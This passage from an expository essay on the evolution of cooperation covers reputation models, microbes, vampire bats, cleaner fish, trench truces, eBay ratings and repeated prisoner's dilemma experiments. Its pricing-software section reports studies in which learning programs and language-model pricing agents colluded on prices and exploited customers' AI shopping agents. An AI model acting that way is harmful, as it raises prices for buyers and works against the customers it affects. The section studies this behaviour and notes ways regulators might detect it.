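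Always Defect is still stable when agents track reputations. Where nobody helps anyone, a good reputation brings no benefit, so agents have no reason to help others to earn one. But cooperation can still emerge from that starting point. In the simulations in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, agents that all began with Always Defect could reach each of the leading eight, and the paper's calculations show that all eight are stable when γ > c/b and nearly every reputation is known.

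### How private records cause disagreement

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone agrees on everyone's reputation. In their model, a single observer watches each interaction and tells the whole population, so even a mistaken report leaves everyone with the same opinion.

In the model from *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), each player keeps its own record of the other players' reputations. Each bystander has a certain probability of seeing an interaction, and sometimes mistakes help for refusal or refusal for help.

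A single perception error can lead good players to refuse to help each other, even when they all follow the same rule. Suppose that Ann helps Ben, but Carl thinks she refused. Carl considers Ann bad, while everyone else considers her good. When Carl meets Ann, he refuses to help her and thinks this is justified. The others see him refuse a good player and mark him as bad. Dora then refuses to help Carl, and he marks her as bad.

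Disagreements between observers are particularly damaging under stern judging. If two observers disagree about a recipient, they will disagree about the donor whatever the donor does, because one thinks it should have helped and the other thinks it should have refused. Even if everyone sees every later action correctly, a disagreement is as likely to spread to another player as to disappear. It spreads when the disputed player is a recipient, and disappears when that player is a donor to someone about whom everyone agrees. New errors add more disagreements, and eventually players' opinions of each other are random. Under simple standing, observers who disagree about the recipient can still agree that a donor who helped is good.

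Hilbe and colleagues let each of the leading eight compete with Always Cooperate and Always Defect in populations of 50. The benefit was five times the cost, bystanders saw 90 per cent of interactions, and 5 per cent of observations were wrong. Consistent standing, under which two bad players should help each other, prevailed 89 per cent of the time. Two others, standing and staying, managed 30 and 24 per cent. Simple standing, stern judging and two more were almost never present, and Always Defect prevailed more than 99 per cent of the time. (The eighth, judging, was common, but the players who used it considered everyone bad and never helped.)

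Four of the rules, including simple standing and stern judging, failed partly because they give a bad player a good reputation for refusing to cooperate with another bad player. Defectors do this whenever they meet each other, so their reputations improve as they become more common. In a mixed population, players using these rules considered between 31 and 50 per cent of defectors good.

Standing and staying have no such loophole, which makes them better at starting cooperation. In a population of 49 defectors, a single player using standing had a 4.3 per cent chance of taking over, and one using staying had a 5.2 per cent chance, compared with 2 per cent for a neutral mutant. Players using these rules can refuse defectors without losing their own reputation, so they lose little while they are rare and gain from each other as they spread. Consistent standing was best at keeping defectors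 out but had only a 1.7 per cent chance of taking over, so, as with direct reciprocity, the best rule for maintaining cooperation is not the best for starting it. These chances may be somewhat too high, because Hilbe and colleagues averaged payoffs over a very large number of rounds, which makes the early losses to defectors negligible.

Even consistent standing does not bring full cooperation. The average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65 per cent. Once errors exceeded 5 per cent, a population in which everyone used consistent standing cooperated less than 70 per cent of the time, even if everyone watched every interaction. Such a population always recovers from a single disagreement, but so slowly that further errors can occur first.

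### Getting observers to agree

Hilbe and colleagues suggest that rules that fail when information is private may work if people discuss what they have seen. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, cites a stronger reason to think that something like this discussion is necessary, which is that no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable if players' opinions are statistically independent.

**Gossip.** In a model by Zhu and colleagues, recipients tell everyone how donors treated them, and donors become recipients in the next round. A donor who refuses saves c now and loses b one round later, so cooperation can be an equilibrium if a payoff in the next round is worth at least c/b times the same payoff now. This requires no central record, but the game must have no known last round, and enough recipients must tell the truth. A recipient gains nothing from an honest report about a donor it will never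 meet again, and cooperation collapses if all reports are false.

Wu's agents average their opinions with those of their neighbours instead. Opinions run from −1 to 1. If nine agents rate someone at 1 and a tenth mistakenly rates the same agent at −1, one round of averaging among all ten brings everyone to 0.8. This nearly removes the mistake, but it would also nearly remove the opinion of a lone witness who was right. Sharing opinions encouraged cooperation both in a group prisoner's dilemma and in a game of harvesting apples that can run out. How much the agents cooperated changed with how far opinions travelled, from nowhere to the whole population. This is weaker evidence about how reputation gets started than it seems, because the agents received a reward that depended on their reputation, whereas in most other models a good reputation has value only if others act on it.

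A shared public record of ratings restores the conditions under which the leading eight norms work. The record can still contain mistakes, but they don't create disagreements because everyone sees the same ratings. However, someone has to keep the record, and everyone else has to trust them.

*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) models shared records that miss some actions. Under a rule such as stern judging, these gaps don't necessarily weaken the incentive to help in a long game. If the record misses half of all actions, a donor who refuses to help has only a 50% chance of getting a bad reputation. But a bad reputation then lasts twice as long on average, because the record may also miss the donor's next good deed. The expected loss from refusing is still b, the benefit of being helped once. The incentive weakens more if donors often can't look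 up a recipient's reputation when deciding whether to help, because the expected loss then falls to bq, where q is the probability that they can.

Observers can also overlook some refusals. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* considers generosity both in how players act and in how they judge. Under one rule of this type, Generous Scoring, a donor who helps becomes good, but one who refuses becomes bad only some of the time. With b = 3, c = 1 and no errors, one refusal in three should make the donor bad. A refusal then saves the donor 1 point and loses them an expected 1/3 × 3 = 1 point later, much as with Generous Tit for Tat. Observers ignore the recipient's reputation, so disagreeing about the recipient can't make them disagree about the donor.

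Under Generous Scoring, however, nobody has a positive reason to cooperate. Glynatsi and colleagues show that every newcomer earns exactly what the existing players earn, whatever it does. Defectors gain no advantage by invading, but selection doesn't remove them either. Generous Scoring is therefore an equilibrium but not evolutionarily stable.

A finer reputation scale can also make judgments more tolerant of mistakes. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) replaces the two reputations, good and bad, with graded scores. One misperceived action then lowers a good player's score slightly instead of giving the player a bad reputation. A real defector presumably also takes longer to lose a good reputation.

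**Taking the other's viewpoint.** When Carl refused Ann, the others judged him by their own opinion of her. If they had used Carl's opinion of her instead, they would have seen that he was following the rule and left his reputation alone. Ann would still lose Carl's help until he next saw her do something good, but their disagreement about her would not lead to further disagreements.

Observers have to know what Carl believed, so they must either ask him or infer it. If they accept his account, any defector can claim to have thought badly of its victim. To infer his beliefs, they need to know what he saw. The Bayesian Reciprocator can make a similar inference only because it assumes that everyone saw the same thing.

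### What more intelligence could supply

A more capable agent could remember more partners, keep more detailed records, and learn a community's rules by watching. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, placed a single learning agent in populations that already followed simple standing or stern judging. They didn't tell the agent the rule or which ratings were good. It built models of the other players from public observations and used these models to work out how each action would affect the way others later treated it. It reached 99 per cent of the payoff available under full cooperation, while several standard learning methods ended up treating everyone alike.

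This tested whether agents could join a cooperative population, not whether they could create one. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which learning agents with public reputations started to cooperate only when the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or gave the learners an extra reward. The agents in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* did start to cooperate from universal defection, so whether cooperation emerges seems to depend on how agents learn as well as on whether they can see reputations.

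An agent cannot infer an event it has no evidence of, however well it reasons. Two perfect reasoners with different evidence can justifiably reach different conclusions about the same person. More intelligence may help them notice the disagreement and share evidence, but then they depend on what others tell them.

Records can also be false. Glynatsi and colleagues worked out how much deception simple standing and stern judging can withstand if reputations are public. Let e be the share of defections that pass for cooperation. With no other errors, the condition for stability is

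b/c > 1/(1 − e).

If the benefit is three times the cost, the rules survive until two-thirds of defections go undetected. If it is 1.25 times the cost, they fail once one-fifth go undetected. The same calculation applies to a single deceiver. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent that can disguise more than two-thirds of its own refusals profits from refusing, however accurate everyone else's records are. Intelligence could help agents both disguise refusals and detect them.

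An agent might escape a bad reputation without forging anything, by coming back under a new name. Nowak and Sigmund did not model this, but their discriminators help strangers, so they would keep helping a defector that changed its name after every refusal. Each refusal saves the defector c, so it gains whenever a new identity costs less than c.

Treating strangers as bad until they have helped someone would remove the advantage of a new identity, because a newcomer would lose about as much as a defector does after a refusal. Honest newcomers would lose just as much, however, and a population that starts with only bad reputations may never begin to cooperate. Hilbe and colleagues found that under staying, nobody in such a population could earn a good reputation. Selection may also work against suspicion, because Nowak and Sigmund found that discriminators who trust strangers more always outcompete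 those who trust them less. Nobody in their model could change identity, though. Where agents can easily do so, the same trust would leave discriminators open to defectors who keep returning as strangers.

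## Observations of microbes, animals, soldiers, traders and pricing software

Biologists and historians have to infer payoffs and strategies from behaviour, whereas a researcher building a model chooses the payoffs and knows every player's strategy. Help that looks like reciprocity may have another explanation. The helper may be related to the recipient, so helping spreads copies of its own genes. Helping may immediately benefit the helper as well as the recipient, so neither would gain by defecting. Or individuals may leave bad partners for better ones without retaliating.

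### Viruses that share a cell

Viruses cannot recognise or remember a partner, but they can still face a prisoner's dilemma. When several viruses infect one cell, they share the proteins each one makes, including those that form their outer shells. According to *Sociovirology*, selection favours a virus that makes less of these proteins and copies itself more, because it can use what the others make.

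The biologists Paul Turner and Lin Chao studied this with phi6, a virus that infects bacteria. *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* describes how they kept six lineages for 250 generations, three with one virus for every 500 bacteria and three with five viruses for every bacterium. If viruses land on cells at random, about one infected cell in a thousand contains more than one virus under the first treatment, compared with about 97 in a hundred under the second.

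The viruses adapted fastest when co-infection was rare, although theory had predicted that frequent co-infection would speed up adaptation because viruses in the same cell can exchange genes. *Microbe Profile* explains that frequent co-infection had favoured viruses that exploited others inside the cell but were worse at exploiting a cell on their own.

In *Prisoner's dilemma in an RNA virus* (1999), Turner and Chao compared the evolved viruses with their ancestors and found the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. The evolved viruses did better than the ancestors when the two shared cells, but a population of evolved viruses did worse than a population of ancestors. *Social Bacteriophages* reports a more extreme result from an experiment with another virus, f1. Repeated co-infection led to mutants that had lost more than 70 per cent of their genome and could reproduce only in cells that also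 contained a complete virus.

The lineages with little co-infection suggest that kinship protects cooperation here. A virus that infects a cell alone shares its proteins only with its own copies, so a mutant that makes less protein harms its own descendants. In the donation game, sharing spreads when rb > c, where r measures how much more likely than chance the recipient is to carry the same gene. This condition, Hamilton's rule, is easy to meet when r is close to 1 and impossible when r is 0. Reciprocity plays no part, because viruses don't change their behaviour in response to each other's.

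### Bacteria that return fire

Retaliation can occur without a brain. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that can infect people, stabs neighbouring cells with poisoned needles, but only after something has pierced or disturbed its own membrane. It fires from the spot where the attacker's needle struck. The response is automatic, and some antibiotics also trigger it.

Smith, Brodmann and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of tit-for-tat in bacteria via the type VI secretion system*, simulated bacterial colonies to study how tit-for-tat could have evolved. Cells that fired back once for each hit usually lost to cells that fired constantly in random directions, because the retaliators always struck second. They also lost to unarmed cells, which never provoked them and grew faster without the burden of a weapon.

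Cells that fired back twice beat the random attackers at every firing rate and cell density tested. They aimed at their attackers, while the random attackers mostly missed, and they used no resources on firing when no enemy was in reach. Removing the advantage in aim usually reversed the result, but removing the advantage of saving resources did not. The retaliators had to survive the first hit, however. When a single hit was enough to kill, firing back twice worked no better than firing back once.

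The researchers then watched real *P. aeruginosa* cells beside cholera bacteria, which fire at random. The *P. aeruginosa* cells fired an average of two times, and up to six, from each site within five minutes. They did not fire at a cholera strain that lacked the weapon.

A fixed response can therefore direct retaliation at the right neighbour, as Axelrod's argument requires. However, the bacteria gain from retaliation by killing their rivals, not by sustaining cooperation. Smith and colleagues know of no other species that retaliates with this weapon, although several fire it at random.

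In some simulations, no type of cell wins permanently. Random attackers beat unarmed cells, strong retaliators beat random attackers, and unarmed cells beat strong retaliators. The repeated prisoner's dilemma produces similar cycles.

### Bats that share food

Vampire bats live on blood, and females often regurgitate some for a companion that has failed to feed that night. Early field studies found that bats gave more food to those that gave them more. *Reciprocity* reviews experiments that found the same pattern. Researchers took a captive bat from its colony, let it go hungry for a day, returned it and recorded which bats fed it.

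Some of this help goes to relatives, but kinship cannot explain all of it. *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships* (Ripperger and Carter, 2021) reports that females feed both kin and non-kin with which they have formed bonds. Researchers can also make sure that bats are unrelated by putting strangers together. *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat* describes a colony formed from bats caught at three sites 120 to 340 kilometres apart.

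Reciprocity is harder to tell from partner choice. Bats form bonds by grooming and roosting together, and Ripperger and Carter found that bonds between females that had spent 21 months together in captivity predicted which of them met while foraging. Bats that spend a lot of time together would tend to feed each other even if they didn't keep track of what they had received. A record of who feeds a hungry bat therefore can't alone show that bats play something like Tit for Tat. An experiment would have to stop one bat from giving and find that its partners then gave it less.

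Similar doubts apply to other animals. When a bird attacks a predator near its nest, neighbours often join in, and field experiments with pied flycatchers support reciprocity as the explanation. But *Game theory in biology* notes that birds that join a mob face less risk than those that start it, and they also benefit if the predator leaves the area. Many of the birds that join belong to other species, so reciprocity would require keeping track of favours across species. The same article cites a review that found that firm evidence of reciprocity in animal societies is rare.

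### Fish that behave better when watched

The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats parasites off larger fish, called clients. It prefers to eat their mucus, which means biting them, and a bitten client visibly jolts. Clients return often. *Arginine Vasotocin Regulation of Interspecific Cooperative Behaviour in a Cleaner Fish* gives an average of 144 visits a day for one species of rabbitfish.

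Other clients can watch while they wait. *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* (Binning, Rey and colleagues, 2017) reports that cleaners generally cooperate more when they have an audience, at least on reefs where both cleaners and clients are plentiful. Some cleaners also exploit the audience. They massage a small client with their fins, which attracts a bystander, and then bite the bystander.

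Kinship cannot explain the cooperation, because cleaner and client belong to different species. Immediate benefit explains why a cleaner eats parasites, but not why it leaves its preferred food, mucus, alone when others are watching. Partner choice remains a strong explanation. A client that has seen a cleaner bite can go elsewhere with little loss to itself, whereas a donor in the image-scoring model damages its own reputation by refusing to help. The fish are therefore evidence that an audience can improve behaviour, but not that individuals make sacrifices for those who have helped others. *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* attributes the quality of cleaning partly to the cleaner's hunger, so reputation is not the only influence.

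### Truces in the trenches

During the First World War, many soldiers on the Western Front avoided killing the enemies opposite them, against their commanders' wishes. Axelrod devotes a chapter of *The Evolution of Cooperation* to these truces. He relies on the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who had studied diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of Britain's 57 divisions.

In Axelrod's account, the players are battalions of about a thousand men, and defecting means shooting to kill. Killing enemy soldiers improves a battalion's chances in a later battle whether or not the enemy is shooting back, but both battalions would rather hold back than suffer equal losses. Battalions that might have met only once in a mobile war faced each other for long periods in the trenches, so each could respond to what the other did. The generals had different payoffs, and equal losses suited the Allied generals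 because they expected to outlast Germany.

Truces began in several ways. Both sides fetched their food after dark, and by November 1914 some sectors had become quiet at that time. Elsewhere, heavy rain interrupted the fighting, which sometimes did not resume when the weather improved. Soldiers also agreed truces by shouting or signalling, but headquarters easily suppressed these and court-martialled several men. Unspoken arrangements lasted longer, such as leaving the enemy's supply roads alone because the enemy could cut off rations in return. Neighbouring units copied arrangements that worked.

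The threat of retaliation kept these truces going. German snipers fired at cottage walls until they had cut a hole, which showed the British what they could do to a man. When one side broke an understanding, the other often fired back two or three times as much. Battalions rotated about every eight days, and the departing men explained the local arrangements to their replacements. Artillery crews had less reason to cooperate because the enemy could not easily hit them, so infantrymen gave them treats and asked them not to start trouble. Some guns fired at the same spot at the same time every evening, which looked aggressive to headquarters but did little harm to the enemy.

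Headquarters could not tell whether soldiers were missing their targets on purpose. One unit kept a coil of German barbed wire and sent headquarters a piece whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no man's land. Raids were much harder to fake. Commanders ordered groups of 10 to 200 men to attack the enemy's trenches, and prisoners or casualties proved that they had done so. Each raid provoked another, and neither side knew when the next would come. The truces collapsed, although the British command had introduced raids for other reasons, such as showing the French that it was doing its part.

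Axelrod's chapter on the truces is in a part of his book called "Cooperation Without Friendship or Foresight", but neither half of that title fits it very well. After one German salvo, a German soldier apologised to the British and blamed the Prussian artillery. Axelrod takes this as a sign that cooperation had made the two sides care about each other. He also writes that the soldiers understood their situation and adapted deliberately rather than blindly. The truces are therefore evidence that enemies can cooperate without a common authority, but they don't show that enemies can do so without intelligence.

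Historians agree that truces happened. Jones, in *Understanding the 1914 Christmas Truce*, says that as many as a hundred eyewitness accounts put this beyond doubt for Christmas 1914, though he thinks the media often misread the sources. Critics dispute Axelrod's explanation. Gelman (2008), in *Methodology as ideology*, argues that the soldiers were generally not in a prisoner's dilemma, because holding fire immediately reduced their own risk. Commanders had to push them into shooting. He notes on the political science site Good Authority that Joanne Gowa made the same point in a 1986 review.

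If Gelman is right, soldiers gained less by shooting at a peaceful enemy (T) than by mutual restraint (R), so they needed no strategy to keep the peace. Axelrod's argument depends on a benefit from shooting that would come only if a battle followed, while the danger of provoking the enemy was immediate. The soldiers' accounts are strong evidence that fear of retaliation restrained them, but much weaker evidence that they would have benefited from shooting if the enemy had not retaliated.

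Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, also points out that two Tit for Tat players would go on retaliating after an attack, whereas exchanges in the trenches died down. Axelrod suggests that the side that started an exchange often chose not to escalate it, and that many shots missed. This fits a more forgiving strategy better than Tit for Tat. Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, conclude that Axelrod's success is greatly overstated, though they consider his account of the trenches arguably the best detailed application of the game to a real case.

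### What a good record is worth to a seller

Online marketplaces are a better place to measure reputation, because strangers trade with one another and everyone sees the same ratings. On the auction site eBay, buyers usually pay first and then trust the seller to send the goods. Established sellers may earn more for reasons other than reputation, such as better descriptions or better stock. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues ruled out these reasons in *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006) by having one dealer sell under several names.

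The dealer, who had a score above 2,000, prepared matched pairs of lots of old postcards. A random draw decided which lot of each pair he would sell under his usual name and which under one of seven new names. Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay about 8.1 per cent more when he used his usual name, though the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from slightly below zero to more than 15 per cent. He also sold 63 per cent of the lots offered under his usual name, against 56 per cent of those offered under the new names.

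Changing identity costs a seller money because newcomers get lower prices. A seller who kept a buyer's money and sent nothing would gain one full price. If he then started again under a new name, the lower price would cancel that gain after about 12 sales, not counting the sales he failed to make. This may deter someone with a long-term business, but not someone who plans to leave soon.

Bad ratings had less effect than expected. In a second experiment with 35 pairs, new sellers with one or two negative ratings did no worse than new sellers with none. Yet bad ratings do help predict later ones. Among eBay sellers with five to 20 positive ratings, those with one earlier neutral or negative rating received another on 2.5 per cent of sales, while those with a clean record received one on 0.7 per cent. Buyers may not have looked closely, since sellers received negative ratings only 1 per cent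 of the time and eBay offered no way to search for them.

Ratings can also become less informative. In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Filippas, Horton and Golden found that scores in an online labour market rose for reasons other than better work. They attributed this to raters' reluctance to harm the people they rated. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio tracked Amazon sellers who bought reviews through Facebook groups. The sellers' ratings and sales rose at first, but when they stopped buying reviews, their ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common.

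### Pricing software

Two competing sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both keep their prices high, but each can gain customers by undercutting the other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple learning programs would come to charge high prices without being told to.

They used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last price that each of two sellers had charged. It kept a table with an estimated value for each of its 15 possible prices after each of the 225 possible pairs, or 3,375 entries in all. After each period it updated the entry it had just used:

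new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value available next).

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is the weight on later profits, corresponding to w. The programs chose prices at random at first, and later nearly always chose the price with the highest estimated value.

Once the pricing programs' behaviour had settled, their profits were 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices. No one had programmed this response. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory, so that they couldn't retaliate, little of the extra profit remained. Lowering the discount factor δ from 0.95 to 0.35 reduced the gain from more than 80 per cent to 16 per cent. The programs had acquired a simple kind of foresight,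 since their estimates included later profits, but none had a model of its rival.

With typical settings, this learning took about 850,000 periods, which is 97 years at one price change an hour or about 19 months at one a minute. But prices began to rise much earlier.

The main evidence from software in actual use comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of adopters, so they looked for abrupt changes in how stations set prices. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks: how often it changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to the oil price and the weather. About a fifth of stations qualified.

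Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, so the researchers based their estimate on how widely each station's brand had adopted it. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), put the average rise in margins at about 15 per cent in an article with the same title as the study. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40 per cent.

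Better forecasts of demand could explain higher margins, but they should have helped stations without competitors too. Adopters in these small markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. German stations must publish their prices, so rivals can see any cut. This fits cooperation that depends on retaliation. But the researchers could not see which software each station used. If competitors bought the same program, its supplier might have been coordinating their prices, so the algorithms would not have needed to learn reciprocity from each other.

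*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of Amazon that found patterns of price changes consistent with unspoken collusion. It also cites evidence that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster software. Sara Fish and colleagues found that language models, the systems behind chatbots, also reach high prices without instructions to collude. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they describe their experiment as the first of its kind. In the model from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), high prices are harder to sustain when sellers differ in patience, because the less patient seller has more to gain by undercutting. Real markets, with many different sellers and programs, may therefore be less prone to collusion than simulations with two identical sellers.

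When sellers cooperate, buyers pay more. In the basic market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, a product that costs 1 to make sells for about 1.47 under competition and about 1.9 under full collusion. Colluding sellers can all gain, whereas some of the programs that colluded in the 2004 tournament gave up points so that others could win. The soldiers' truces similarly saved lives on both sides but hindered the soldiers' own armies, and viruses that share proteins destroy their host in the process.

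Colluding parties can harm customers even when they don't compete with each other. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work in which online platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. Most competition laws target explicit agreements, but these programs can collude without one. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that punish a rival for cutting its price.

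## Laboratory experiments with people

In a laboratory, experimenters can set the payoffs and the chance of another meeting, and change one at a time.

### The chance of another round

The first experiments on the continuation probability, w, found that it had only a small effect on cooperation. In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the method of letting a random draw decide after each round whether the game continued. First-round cooperation rose from 19 per cent at w = 0.105 to 36 per cent at w = 0.895, but each person played only one game at each value of w.

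In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 New York University students play 23 to 77 games each, which gave them time to learn. Each game matched a student with a randomly drawn partner. Defecting against a cooperator earned 50 points, mutual defection 25 and cooperating with a defector 12. Mutual cooperation earned 32, 40 or 48, and w, the probability of another round, was 1/2 or 3/4. Each student faced only one of the six combinations of w and the reward for mutual cooperation.

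By the formula for grim trigger, w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), cooperation can be an equilibrium if w is at least 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08 for the three rewards, respectively. Of the six combinations of reward and w, only a reward of 32 with w = 1/2 does not meet this condition. With that combination, first-round cooperation fell from 29 per cent in games that began within a session's first ten rounds to under 6 per cent in games that began a hundred rounds later. In the other five, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell, even though cooperation could be an equilibrium in all of them.

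The formula assumes that the partner will cooperate, and a real player can't be sure of that. Suppose that the partner plays either grim trigger or Always Defect, with a reward of 48 and w = 3/4. Grim trigger earns 192 points on average against itself and 87 against a defector. Always Defect earns 125 and 100. If p is the chance that the partner plays grim trigger, cooperating is better when

192p + 87(1 − p) > 125p + 100(1 − p),

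which gives p > 13/80, or about 16 per cent. This is the same calculation that gave the share of Tit for Tat players needed to invade a randomly mixing population. There p was a fact about the population, and here it is what a player has to believe.

| Reward | w | Belief needed | Cooperation in first game | Cooperation over all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | No belief is enough | 34% | 10% |
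| 40 | 1/2 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 48 | 1/2 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 32 | 3/4 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 40 | 3/4 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 3/4 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

The last two columns count first rounds only. Average cooperation over the session was lower than at the start if the initial share of cooperators was below the required belief, and higher if it was above, except with a reward of 48 and w = 1/2. The rule is rough, and sessions with identical payoffs could end with very different cooperation rates.

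People seem to have estimated p from their own games. With a reward of 40 and w = 3/4, a student was 34 percentage points more likely to open a game by cooperating if their last partner had opened that way. Each extra round in the previous game added about 2 percentage points. So chance differences in early partners and game lengths could affect how much a group ended up cooperating.

In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018), Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. The early experiments had used beginners, so they estimated from these data what Roth and Murnighan would have seen with more experienced players. By their estimate, raising w, the chance of another round, from 0.105 to 0.895 adds about 14 percentage points to first-round cooperation in the first game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth.

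Most of this cooperation seems to come from foresight rather than kindness. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games of known length with games that ended at random but were equally long on average. People cooperated more when the end was random. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey describes an experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens in which players could make one choice in case the round was the last and another in case it was not. They defected more in the last round, and few cooperated in it even when they knew their partner had. In another of the surveyed experiments, people who gave more money to a passive stranger did not cooperate more in repeated games where cooperation could be an equilibrium. Most said they were trying to earn the most points in the long run.

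People used simple strategies. Always Defect, grim trigger and Tit for Tat together accounted for most play in 15 of the 17 sets of conditions for which researchers had estimated strategies or asked people for them. Win-stay lose-shift, which did well in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, was never common. People also coped with action errors better than the simulations of Tit for Tat suggest. When Drew Fudenberg and colleagues reversed one move in eight at random, first-round cooperation was about as high as the pooled data predict for games without errors, or higher.

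### A known last round

If both players know when the game will end, backward induction predicts defection from the first round. Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether people learn this. With practice, players began defecting sooner in some experiments and later in others.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five of these experiments, with 340 subjects, and ran a new one in which students played up to 30 games of either four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation paid 51 points a round and mutual defection 39. When only one player defected, the defector earned 63 points and the cooperator 22 in the easier version, compared with 87 and 5 in the harder version.

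| Game | Belief needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Harder, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easier, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easier, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

The second column again compares grim trigger with Always Defect. In the harder four-round game, two grim trigger players earn 204 points each, and a defector facing one of them also earns 204, so cooperating earns no more than defecting even when the other player is certain to reciprocate.

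The games in the middle two rows test the common explanation that people cooperate in long games because they can't reason back through so many rounds. The eight-round game needs twice as many steps of reasoning as the four-round game, but Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that cooperating requires the same belief about the other player in both. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two games. Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly because players have more to gain from it.

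The earlier experiments seemed to disagree because players learn two things that have opposite effects on cooperation. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice they settle on a plan to cooperate until a chosen round, as long as their partner does too, and then defect, which reduces early defections. In the easier eight-round game, the share of play that fitted such a plan rose from 57 per cent in the first game to 89 per cent in the last. But players also learn to defect just before they expect their partner to, so the chosen round gets earlier. Among pairs that got past the first round, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved one round earlier with every ten games.

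The programs in the LessWrong tournament moved in the same direction through selection alone, over hundreds of generations. People moved faster, though still slowly. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student in the easier eight-round game and used the models to simulate a thousand further games. Cooperation was still declining at the end but had not disappeared from the early rounds. In the other three games, it soon dropped below 10 per cent.

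The simulations are also relevant to the theory of Kreps and colleagues, in which the suspicion that a few players are reciprocators keeps everyone else cooperating. When Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative students from the simulated population, cooperation unravelled only slightly faster. A simpler explanation for the slow decline is that ending cooperation a round or two late reduced these players' payoffs very little.

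### Intelligence

The economist Garett Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, a college admission test. Jones suggests that more intelligent groups are more patient and perceptive, which is what Axelrod advised players to be.

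The result held up under several statistical checks, but it is a correlation across universities. Universities with high average scores may also have richer students, or students who expect to meet again after the experiment. The averages also cover the whole university, and the participants may not have been typical. Even if intelligence was the cause, we can't tell from this comparison whether intelligent people cooperate more or whether anyone would cooperate more around them.

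Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, dealt with much of this by sorting people within one university. Their treatments involved 792 people in total, mostly students at Warwick. Volunteers took a reasoning test, and on a later day higher and lower scorers played in separate sessions. The researchers generally didn't tell them how they had been sorted, and hardly anyone guessed.

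The experiment used the payoffs of the most favourable New York game, with 48 points for mutual cooperation and 50 for defecting on a cooperator. The value of w was 0.75. Both groups began with similar rates of cooperation, but the rate rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the higher-scoring group and stayed at about 40 per cent in the lower-scoring group.

The difference arose largely because people in the lower-scoring group were more likely to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated. This mistake gains 2 points at once but, against a grim trigger player, loses an expected 69 points later. Partners retaliated, and the losses accumulated. After a partner's defection, the higher-scoring group defected at least as often as the lower-scoring group. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel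 good.

Proto and colleagues compare the mistake to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it when it matters. To test this, they used games with and without a temptation to break an agreement:

- In the stag hunt, two players do best by cooperating, and neither can gain by departing from this even for one round. Both groups soon cooperated and kept doing so.
- In the battle of the sexes, players do best by taking turns at getting the better payoff. The higher-scoring group got there slightly faster, but once pairs were taking turns, both groups kept to it equally well.
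- In a modified version where breaking a compromise gains 4 points at once and costs more later, the groups diverged again.

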